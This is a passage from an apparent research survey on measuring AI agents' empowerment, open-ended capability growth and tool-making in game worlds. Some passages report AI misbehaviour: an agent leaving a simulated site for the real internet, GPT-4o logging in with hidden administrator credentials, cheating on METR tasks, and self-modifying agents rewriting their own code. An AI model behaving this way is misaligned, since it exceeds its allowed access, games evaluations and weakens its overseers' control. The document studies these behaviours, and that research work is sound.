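Song and colleagues first tested this on text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could compute the true values. The estimates for individual states correlated with those values at 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the observations at random, a method that counted each wording as a separate state had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid game, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut an agent's empowerment in that game from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

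They then ran four language models on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and compared empowerment with reward for completing tasks quickly. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, but only 0.39 when they pooled all the sites. With so few models per site, these correlations are suggestive at best. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, larger versions of the model Qwen2.5 had more empowerment and more reward.

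The exceptions are more informative. On a shopping site, empowerment was unrelated to reward, probably because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where even the best model passed only 7%, smaller models had higher empowerment scores. They invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the method counted these as results the agent had brought about, which is the same problem as in the pebble example.

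On a copy of Reddit, Qwen had high empowerment but did badly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulated site for the real internet. The high value is an error if empowerment is meant to predict task success, but correct if it is meant to show whether an agent has acquired options that its designers didn't list.

Song and colleagues tested that use directly by hiding an administrator's login details on a web page. GPT-4o, with a short memory, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can be. The benchmark gives no reward for logging in, and the estimator had no input marking it as important.

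This method does not need a list of states, but it uses an embedding model trained on earlier text to distinguish one text from another. The method detects an invention if the agent has used it in the recorded runs and its description differs from earlier ones. It does not detect an invention that the agent knows about but is saving for later.

### Scoring new concepts

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply the channel idea to the agent's own model of the world. The inputs are edits to the model, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, and the outputs are the models that result. *Representational empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

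$$\mathcal{R}_T(z)=\sup_{\rho} I(U;Z_T\mid Z_0=z)$$

Here z is the agent's present model and its library of reusable concepts, U is a sequence of T edits, Z_T is the model and library after those edits, and ρ is the probability that the agent chooses each sequence. If the agent can reach eight different models with one edit, it has 3 bits of power.

Two models can differ without changing what the agent can do, for example when one only renames a concept. Dai and colleagues therefore compare models by which goals the agent achieves when it plans with them. If the eight models lead to only two different sets of achieved goals, the 3 bits fall to 1.

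Their first experiment tested whether people choose concepts this way. Seventy participants worked out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another's temperature, colour and weight, and chose at each step whether to observe at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Representational empowerment favours medium resolution in this setting, and participants chose it 43% of the time, against 38% for fine and 19% for coarse. Their use of medium rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than the alternatives, including ordinary empowerment and the amount of information gained. Ordinary empowerment, however, better predicted which flasks people experimented on. People who used medium more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24). In matched simulations, choosing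 concepts by representational empowerment helped agents more than exploration did, both in recovering enough of the causal structure and in applying what they had learned to new tasks.

Those experiments offered a fixed list of resolutions. In the last experiment, a language model proposed new concepts for a planning program, so nobody could list the candidates. A candidate's score is the total increase in success rate it brings on sampled goals that are currently blocked, multiplied by an estimate of its validity, minus a penalty for complexity. For example, if "windmill" raises the success rate for grinding grain from 0.1 to 0.9, its estimated validity is 0.8, and its penalty is 0.1, then its score is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54. The agent keeps the concept if its successes are reliable. Agents using this score built smaller concept libraries than the baselines did, and those libraries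 worked better on new tasks. The advantage disappeared when the score was removed.

This measure deals more directly with newly conceived options than the others in this section, because it counts a concept's value before the agent has built anything lasting with it. The exact definition fixes a finite set of edits. The open-vocabulary version replaces that set with whatever the language model can express in a formal planning language, and it relies on a sample of goals. If the sample includes no goal that needs the windmill, the windmill has a drawback but no measured benefit, so the agent discards it.

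### Human power as attainable goals

Goals are also the basis of a measure that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose for AI systems whose aim would be to preserve and increase people's power. They object that a channel's capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals. For a person h in state s, their measure is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

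C is the probability that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can attain any of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ is above 1 so that reliable control counts for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, certainty of attaining either of two goals is worth 1 bit, while an even chance at any of four is worth 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would be worth 1 bit.

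C depends on how people actually behave when they pursue a goal, including what they know and the mistakes they make. Learning how to build a windmill can therefore raise a person's power even if the materials were already there. Heitzig and Potham also require that adding an unattainable goal leaves the measure unchanged, so a modeller can include speculative goals that begin to count when they become attainable.

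The measure needs a list of states, since it defines a goal as a set of states in a finite model of the world. Inventions outside that model therefore don't count. The result also depends on how goals are divided. Splitting every goal into two equally attainable ones adds 1 bit to everyone's measured power and doesn't change comparisons between people, but splitting only the goals that concern windmills raises the measured power of people who can build windmills relative to others.

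To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with least:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

If ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. Suppose an invention then raises one of them to 10 bits and lowers the other to 1 bit, as a lock-picking method might if only one of them had it. P falls slightly, to 0.997, even though one person gained eight bits and the other lost only one.

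## How can growth in capability be measured when its products cannot be listed?

Capability growth is the rate at which the set of things an agent can do expands. Empowerment and similar measures don't capture it because they describe an agent's power at one moment. They give the same score to two workshops that offer the same options today, even if one gains a new option every week and the other gains one every year. Nobody can list an agent's future abilities in advance, so we can't measure growth ahead of time by comparing lists from two dates. Some researchers instead look for signs of growth that don't require a list, such as how much a system's later products surprise someone who has studied the earlier ones.

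### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. These things, which they call artifacts, might be tools, game strategies or scientific papers. After studying the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is *novel* if

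$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Whichever future artifact we pick, a later one is even harder to predict from what the observer knows now. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Studying more of the sequence then always improves the prediction of any given later artifact.

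Suppose the loss is T − t, the number of generations between the last mill an observer has studied and the one being predicted. This loss meets both conditions. When the observer has studied three generations, the loss is 1 for the fourth and 7 for the tenth. Once the observer has studied nine, the loss for the tenth falls from 7 to 1.

A television that shows random noise is not novel. The observer may need time to learn how often each pixel lights up, but every frame comes from the same distribution, so later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues then imagine someone switching the television at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones, so the sequence is not learnable. The definition therefore excludes the random room that Lucas and Precup's agent preferred.

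A system that masters its game also fails to stay open-ended. Suppose a program learns noughts and crosses, and the artifacts are its successive versions. Once it plays perfectly, the versions stop changing and novelty ends. The same happens more slowly in richer worlds. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, produced novelty that began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system *finitely* open-ended, with a time horizon of one month.

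The novelty condition requires an endless series of artifacts, each with a higher loss than the last. If the system is deterministic and the observer makes a single prediction for the whole future, each possible artifact has only one loss, so a finite number of artifacts cannot supply such a series. The definition doesn't require a list of artifacts, but in this case it does require that infinitely many be possible.

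The history of technology comes closest to passing. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads a laboratory's papers in order. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones. Strictly, though, learnability requires every additional piece of history to help with every later artifact, and studying airships in the 1920s could easily have worsened someone's forecast of air travel in 1960. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which more history may increase the loss only with small probability. Technology has plausibly met that version so far, though no finite record can show that novelty will continue.

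Neither condition sets a minimum size for a change in loss, so the loss can rise forever without passing 1, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The definition therefore covers whether novelty continues but not how fast it arrives. To get a rate, one could hold t fixed and measure how steeply the loss rises with T. For the mills, it rises by one unit per generation.

### Whose surprise?

Any measure of this growth depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An oracle that knows the perfect strategy and tracks only how each version of the program fares against that strategy never finds anything new. Expert players find the versions novel and can learn from them. An average player is surprised earlier in training but eventually cannot learn from such unusual play, so the program stops being open-ended for that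 player.

The observer also decides which differences matter by choosing the loss. An observer who doesn't care where a robot puts a pebble can ignore the pebble's millions of possible positions. This deals with the pebble problem, but choosing the loss now requires the judgment that the modeller used to make when choosing the states. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowing the system. They argue that the definition is objective once the observer is fixed, since anyone can test how well that observer predicts. Adams and colleagues defined open-endedness without an observer, but their definition relied on knowing how many states an isolated organism has.

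The measure can fail when people most need it. If an AI system's inventions become too strange for anyone to understand, the system is no longer open-ended for us, although its abilities may be growing faster than ever. A falling score could mean either that the system has stopped inventing new things or that observers can no longer understand what it invents.

Surprise also differs from power. An agent that predictably doubles its stock of steel every year gains many options but surprises nobody. A program that writes ever stranger and more intricate poems could surprise its readers indefinitely without being able to do anything else. A claim about power-seeking requires measuring what the agent can bring about, and novelty is at best a sign of that.

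Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the language models of the time were not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed set of data cannot forever produce output that is novel to an observer who can model that data. No person can model that data, however, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could recombine ideas without end if something outside it checked the results. Proof checkers and experiments provide such checks, and the algorithms that AI systems found in November 2026 were new to specialists.

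### Counting what lasts

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues developed *evolutionary activity statistics* for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Each component of an evolving system, such as a species, has a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. Some components last through luck, so researchers subtract the persistence they would expect without selection.

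Suppose a valley has three mill designs, in use for 30, 12 and 3 years. If millers copied designs at random, a design would typically last about 3 years. Subtracting those 3 years from each design's time in use leaves 27, 9 and 0 years of activity. The average, 12 years, is the *mean cumulative activity*. A second statistic, *new activity*, covers components (here, mill designs) that have only recently lasted longer than chance would explain. A third, *diversity*, is the number of components present.

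Nobody has to foresee a component, because its counter starts when it appears. In a test based on these statistics, evolution counts as unbounded only if new activity never stops, as *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) explains. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the fossil record since the Cambrian strongly shows the pattern of the highest class. None of the artificial worlds Bedau had tested showed it, including Echo and Tierra. Most artificial systems still reach a plateau, as *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes.

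The statistics have serious limits as a measure of an agent's growth. As with states, someone must decide what counts as one component. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* adds that the measures do not distinguish inventions that build on earlier ones from mere recombinations. Persistence is also a poor guide to power. A method for opening every lock in town could make its owner rich in one night, but its counter would barely rise if the method were never used again.

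### When the list runs out

AI developers have mostly measured progress with fixed lists of tasks, which stop being informative once models can do nearly everything on them. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98% and calls the tier saturated. Even a far better model could now gain at most 2.4 points. A higher score also only ever meant that a model solved more of these problems, and did not measure how much more it could do.

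METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replaces the percentage with a length of time. Its testers pay skilled professionals to do each task and record how long it takes them. They then fit a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time L, the agent's chance of success has the form

$$p(L)=\frac{1}{1+(L/h)^{b}}$$

Here h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and b describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 8 hours and b = 1, the agent completes a third of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

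A scale in hours can remain useful after any particular list of tasks becomes too easy, because testers can add longer ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published the latest version on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that the time horizon has reached about a human work week and doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold a year.

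The growth rate is more robust than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels when we compare them. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might not cancel.

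A steady doubling time means steady growth in ability only if each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

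The measure also depends on people being able to do the task. An invention that nobody has made has no human completion time, so testers can only guess at one. This makes the measure least reliable for new inventions, which matter most to a study of option creation.

Testers must also decide which ways of succeeding count. METR's long-task score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. A cheat the testers did not foresee is a new option for the agent, so the lower figure leaves out part of what the agent could do. But the higher figure may overstate its skills.

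Figures from ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability and finds that extrapolations from METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees.

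Much of the gap probably comes from judgment, which is hard to test automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In the same report, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. These abilities are also growing, but nobody can yet reliably estimate their doubling time.

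### Asking a model to find the abilities

People can ask an AI model to invent tasks instead of writing them themselves. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a scientist that keeps proposing new tasks for a second model, which may be a copy of itself, and judges the answers. The method found thousands of abilities, along with surprising failures, in models from several companies. In large surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

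No one needs to list the abilities beforehand, but the scientist model has to generate each task and identify a good answer. If neither the scientist model nor the people checking it have the concept of a windmill, the search will miss an ability to build one. The number of abilities found is therefore a minimum, and will tend to rise if the search runs longer.

The total also depends on how the scientist model divides abilities. Suppose the scientist finds 1,000 abilities in an old model and 2,000 in a new one. The new model may be able to do twice as much, or the scientist may have split "writes poems" into sonnets, limericks and so on. A fairer test of growth would give both models the same tasks, including those the search devised for either model, and count the tasks that only the new one can do. This count still doesn't measure how much each ability matters.

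### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some coding agents improve by changing their own programs, which lets researchers watch capability grow inside a single system. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent and an archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, have it repeat these steps:

1. Select agents from the archive to act as parents.
2. Let each parent modify its own code, for example by adding a better tool for editing files.
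3. Test the resulting agent on coding tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, and discard it otherwise.

Keeping many agents lets one with a mediocre score become the ancestor of a much better one. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

Nobody listed in advance the changes that the agents made to themselves, but the usefulness of those changes is measured on a fixed list of coding tasks, which will saturate like any other. The scores also do not give the rate of useful novelties. Measuring that rate would require deciding which changes count as separate inventions and how much of the gain each one brought.

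The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to measuring growth itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it evaluates an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent together with its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its three descendants score 41%, 42% and 43%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants score 35%, 50% and 55%. Although A is the better programmer today, B is the better ancestor because its descendants average about 47%, compared with 42% for A's. The measure is useful only if past descendants are a good guide to future ones, and the long plateaus in models of recombination give some reason to doubt that.

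In Zhang and colleagues' system, agents could rewrite their own code but not the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. Gödel Agent (2024) and Hyperagents (2026) also let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains. The fixed part of such a system gives a designer little basis for forecasting its growth.

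AI companies may already be going through a larger version of this process. METR estimates that progress on an Anthropic benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, but has no decisive evidence.

### Would most goals favour faster growth?

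A power-seeking claim about growth would be that, for most goals, agents prefer actions that make their abilities grow faster. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for a similar idea, that most intelligent agents would want to improve themselves, and Bostrom also expected them to want better technology.

The claim cannot hold for every agent. Suppose a storehouse always offers ten options, while a workshop starts with one and doubles the number at each step. The agent uses its favorite available option at each step, and each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the first step prefers the storehouse for 10/11 of the possible rankings of the options. Averaged over goals, the workshop's total discounted value exceeds the storehouse's only if the discount rate γ is above about 0.92. Even a perfectly patient agent gains little from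 the workshop in the long run, because no option can be worth more than 1.

In a fixed MDP, the claim is hard even to state, because the set of reachable states never grows. One could count only the states within ten steps, but the result would then depend on the number ten. A proof about real growth would need several things that the existing theorems lack:

1. A measure of ability that stays the same when new kinds of product appear. Otherwise a change in the measure could pass for growth.
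2. A rule for what each goal assigns to products that nobody has thought of. Rewarding features such as food provides one only for inventions that supply familiar goods.
3. A way to compare two roads that both produce inventions without end. Infinite lists of final states tie, but growth rates might break the tie.
4. A link from more options to more value, which depends on the agent's patience, on the distribution of values and on what growth costs.
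5. An assumption about whether the agent suspects that the workshop will be productive.

Part of the claim follows from existing results. If the faster-growing path always offers everything the slower one does and sometimes more, then no goal favours the slower path, by Tarsney's argument from inclusion. This covers a workshop that starts level with the storehouse, but not one that starts behind. The turnpike theorem covers sacrifices for growth, but only for a fixed list of goods and planners who always want more. Neither result shows whether most goals favour the faster path when it starts with less and its products are unknown.

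### What designers cannot foresee

Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems become increasingly unpredictable by design. This follows from the novelty condition if the designers are among the observers. Given what they know at any one time, any artifact they consider will be followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Such a system might discover something dangerous, and the danger is greater if it can act on its discoveries at once.

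Learnability offers some protection if people keep up. In the example of the mills, the loss for the next generation is always 1 if the observer has studied every earlier one. Suppose instead that a system produces a new generation every week and people need two weeks to understand each. After a year, they have studied 26 of 52 generations, and their loss for the next one is 27. Hughes and colleagues therefore prefer systems that explain their products or have the goal of teaching people. For people to keep up in this example, such teaching would have to halve the time they need, or the system would have to slow down.

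They also want people to guide the search. Human feedback could direct a system towards useful discoveries, and the system should alert people to unexpected and important ones. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows how to direct such a system effectively towards a goal while keeping it open-ended.

Another proposal borrows methods for limiting the side effects of an agent's exploration. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) describes one that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. This would discourage power-seeking, but it would also discourage most useful inventions, since they increase what an agent can achieve. Designers must also choose the other goals, and an invention that affects none of them incurs no penalty.

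Hughes and colleagues expect that some failures will be impossible to predict, even if every part of a system is safe on its own. They recommend that governments be ready to change rules quickly, and that people and AI systems work together to monitor new risks, respond to them and become safer with each failure. Learning from a failure requires people to notice it in time and still be able to correct it.

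## What have agents done in worlds where they can build things?

Several experiments have put agents into game worlds where they can stack blocks, make tools or combine materials. Agents that seek empowerment build things there without being rewarded for any particular product. People and some language models also favour products that lead to further products. How much these results show about power-seeking depends on each experiment's rewards and on what the rules of its world allowed.

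### Stairs, bridges and lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes a small world of cubes inspired by Minecraft. Each location is empty or holds either a block of earth or the agent. On each turn, the agent can step in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block at a time and climb a step one block high.

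The agent has an exact model of this world. For each of its twelve actions, it simulates the result, then simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts the different positions where they end. The logarithm of that count is its estimate of empowerment, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent counts only positions, so it would treat a windmill as something to climb or walk around.

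The first test took place in a column three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lower five levels. Over 1,000 turns, a climbing agent usually dug down and stacked the blocks it had removed into a staircase to the upper levels. A flying agent cleared blocks away, since they only obstructed it. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because digging would have trapped it lower down. Its count of reachable positions already included those it could reach by digging, so it did not have to dig for them to count.

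Salge and colleagues also suggest testing whether an agent has changed the world or only its own place in it by removing it and putting another agent somewhere in the same world. The newcomer would gain nothing if the first agent had only walked to a good spot in a maze, but a staircase immediately gives more options to a newcomer that can climb. When they estimated empowerment for other kinds of agent in the same position, they found that the finished staircase gave less empowerment to an agent that flew or could not climb. Which changes counted as improvements therefore depended on the agent's body, even though all three agents followed the same rule.

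In the second test, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. Nearly every agent immediately built a bridge. The agent did not plan this, though an observer might think it had. It looks 15 steps ahead to judge a situation but compares only the situations one step away. Building the bridge means picking up a block, carrying it to the stream, putting it down and walking across. Each of these steps seems to raise the count, probably because a random sequence then needs fewer correct actions to reach the far side.

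This method works best when every step towards an invention adds options. If the early steps reduce them, as burning wood to make charcoal might, the agent will tend to turn back. Random sampling sometimes helps, because errors in the counts can lead the agent to continue despite a small drop in options.

The agent knows every rule of its world, but sampling also makes it overlook options, including most inventions that need a precise recipe. If one random sequence in a thousand reaches some position, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it. But twelve actions allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of 15 steps, so a position that only one of them reaches will almost never appear in the count.

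In the third test, lava spread across the ground every five turns. Most often, the agent put down a block and stood on it. Sometimes it dug a shelter underground and sealed the roof, and sometimes it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench, usually by adding to blocks it had already happened to place. No agent died in about 50 trials, although the reward had no term for lava. A dead agent cannot move, so every sequence of actions ends in the same place, which makes the count 1 and its logarithm 0.

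### Two policies in Craftax-Classic

An agent cannot count its futures this way in a large world whose rules it has to learn. Ji and colleagues trained agents in the tool-making game Craftax-Classic, where a player sees only part of the map and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe. The agents were rewarded only for empowerment over 12 features of their inventory, not for achievements.

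The method estimates potential empowerment (the most control available to the agent) by training two policies together, which we call the gathering policy and the skill policy.

1. The gathering policy plays the first 100 steps of a game.
2. The program draws a "skill", a list of 16 random numbers, and the skill policy acts on it for up to 900 steps.
3. A classifier compares the inventory at the start of the skill with a later inventory and tries to tell which skill the program drew. The skill policy earns more when this is easy, so it learns skills with different results.
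4. In each state it visits, the gathering policy earns the average score that eight randomly drawn skills are expected to achieve from there.

Suppose there were only eight skills. In an empty field where none of them changes the inventory, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the field is worth 0 bits. Beside a crafting table, with plenty of wood available, the eight skills might produce eight different inventories. The classifier could then identify the skill every time, and the position would be worth 3 bits. The gathering policy therefore learns to collect wood and find or build a table, and the skill policy learns to use them.

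The estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment because it includes only results that the skill policy has learned to produce. A recipe the agent has never carried out adds nothing to the estimate, so the method can reward an invention only after the agent has discovered it by chance.

After a billion training steps, Ji and colleagues' agents consistently reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements in a game. The best earlier method without an outside reward reached about 5.5 in the same number of steps. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its billion steps exclude the simulated steps used to train the classifier, about 0.9 for each step counted.

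A good deal of the improvement came from encouraging exploration early in training, not only from seeking empowerment. A true estimate of empowerment needs a term that discourages exploration, so the skill policy's reward omits this term for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. Agents trained with the term from the start reached far fewer achievements. Leaving it out throughout training let agents reach more than nine, but their scores no longer estimated empowerment.

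In one game, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a tree, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on which skill it used. The agents learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they also enclosed themselves at night in "houses" made of plants and crafting tables. A house is not part of the inventory, so its value to the agent was presumably protection. The evidence for houses is pictures from selected games, with no count of how often agents built them.

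The same method produced less in BuilderBench, a test in which a robotic gripper can move three cubes. The gathering policy brought the gripper to the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. The reward depended only on the cubes' positions, and scattering them was one way to produce distinguishable results, so the agent had no reason to build anything in particular even though it could move the cubes.

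### When the goal is something else

These agents sought options because options were their goal, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern agents that seek options as a means to other goals. To test the theorems directly, one would draw many goals at random, train an agent on each, and count how many agents make tools. The experiments described here include only a few goals other than having options.

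Ji and colleagues also compared their agents with one that received a reward of 1 for every step until it died. This agent learned to survive but not to do any complex crafting, a result they report without figures. This is probably because making tools does not help a player survive in the game. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Crafter, the original version of the game, where a player needs food, water and sleep and has to deal with monsters. An agent rewarded only for surviving therefore gains nothing by making a pickaxe, and may put itself in danger while doing so.

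Empowerment gave the agents a reason to survive, but an agent trying only to survive had no reason to pursue empowerment. This fits Tarsney's analysis, in which a small drawback is enough to deter an agent from inventing something it would not use. Staying alive helps with almost any goal in such a world, while a pickaxe helps only with goals that involve mining.

Lidayan and colleagues trained agents on three further goals, using 13 agents per goal and a million training steps per agent. The first group earned rewards for achievements, with a small bonus or penalty for gaining or losing health. The second earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the third for visiting as varied a range of states as possible. A fourth group acted at random. No group earned rewards for empowerment, which the researchers calculated afterwards from records of play.

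Empowerment here is the sum, over each state a player had been in, of how much its next action determined what followed, with untried actions treated as unpredictable. It measures the control a player has experienced rather than everything the game allows. The agents that sought achievements ended with more empowerment than those that sought varied states, and the agents that sought unfamiliar situations did not surpass the achievement seekers. An agent can therefore gain control while pursuing another goal. But this goal rewarded making tools, so part of that control was included in the goal itself.

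In the same study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes without an objective or a score. In about 2,700 actions each, the adults explored further on every measure than the agents that sought novelty or variety, and reached higher empowerment than any group of trained agents. The adults also already knew about trees, axes and monsters from experience, which the agents lacked. Many participants had played Minecraft, but this made little difference to their performance.

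Adults and children who reached more achievements also tended to have more empowerment. This doesn't establish that they wanted empowerment, because the measure adds up control over all the states a player has been in, so anyone who sees more of the game will tend to score higher whatever their motive. People may also have built things because they had set themselves particular goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. With so few children, this is only weak evidence, and keen players may talk about goals more.

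### Which ingredient would you try next?

In the game Little Alchemy 2, players do almost nothing except create options. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time. A successful combination gives them a new element that they can reuse without limit. The game contains 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 unpaid players. On average, they made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements, but nine found all 720. In the study, an element is empowering if it can lead to many others, so empowerment is a count of elements rather than a measure in bits. "Human" leads to 83 further elements, while "alien" leads only to a UFO.

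Players do not know these numbers when they choose, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to predict from the meanings of words which combinations would work and what they would make. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random available alternative. In a statistical model of these choices, expected empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for elements the player had rarely used had a weight of 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering elements that led to many others, whereas recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

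A combination that fails opens no further options, so players who only wanted their next attempt to succeed would also seem to favour empowerment. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. With the game's true numbers, empowerment still helped to predict choices, but its weight was only 0.08. Much of the apparent preference for options was therefore probably a preference for combinations that work. Players also had a strong habit of reusing recent elements, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt.

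A follow-up experiment used two smaller versions of the game in which the same combinations worked. *Tiny Alchemy* showed players ordinary words and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* removed the meaning by giving each element a nonsense name and a scrambled picture.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
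| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on rarely used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two games have the same states and transitions, so POWER, potential empowerment, and the result of any vote among permuted goals would be the same in both. Yet only players who could guess what an element might be good for chose it for that reason. An observer who knows every state still needs to know what the agent can foresee.

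Players of both small versions earned money for finding new elements, so an element that led to many others was a means to more pay. They were creating options for the sake of a further goal. This case is especially favourable because the goal was itself a larger collection.

### Language models at the same game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave language models the rules of Little Alchemy 2, their current elements and a record of past attempts, and asked them to discover new elements. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177 elements on average, and people found 42. GPT-4o found 35, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human level.

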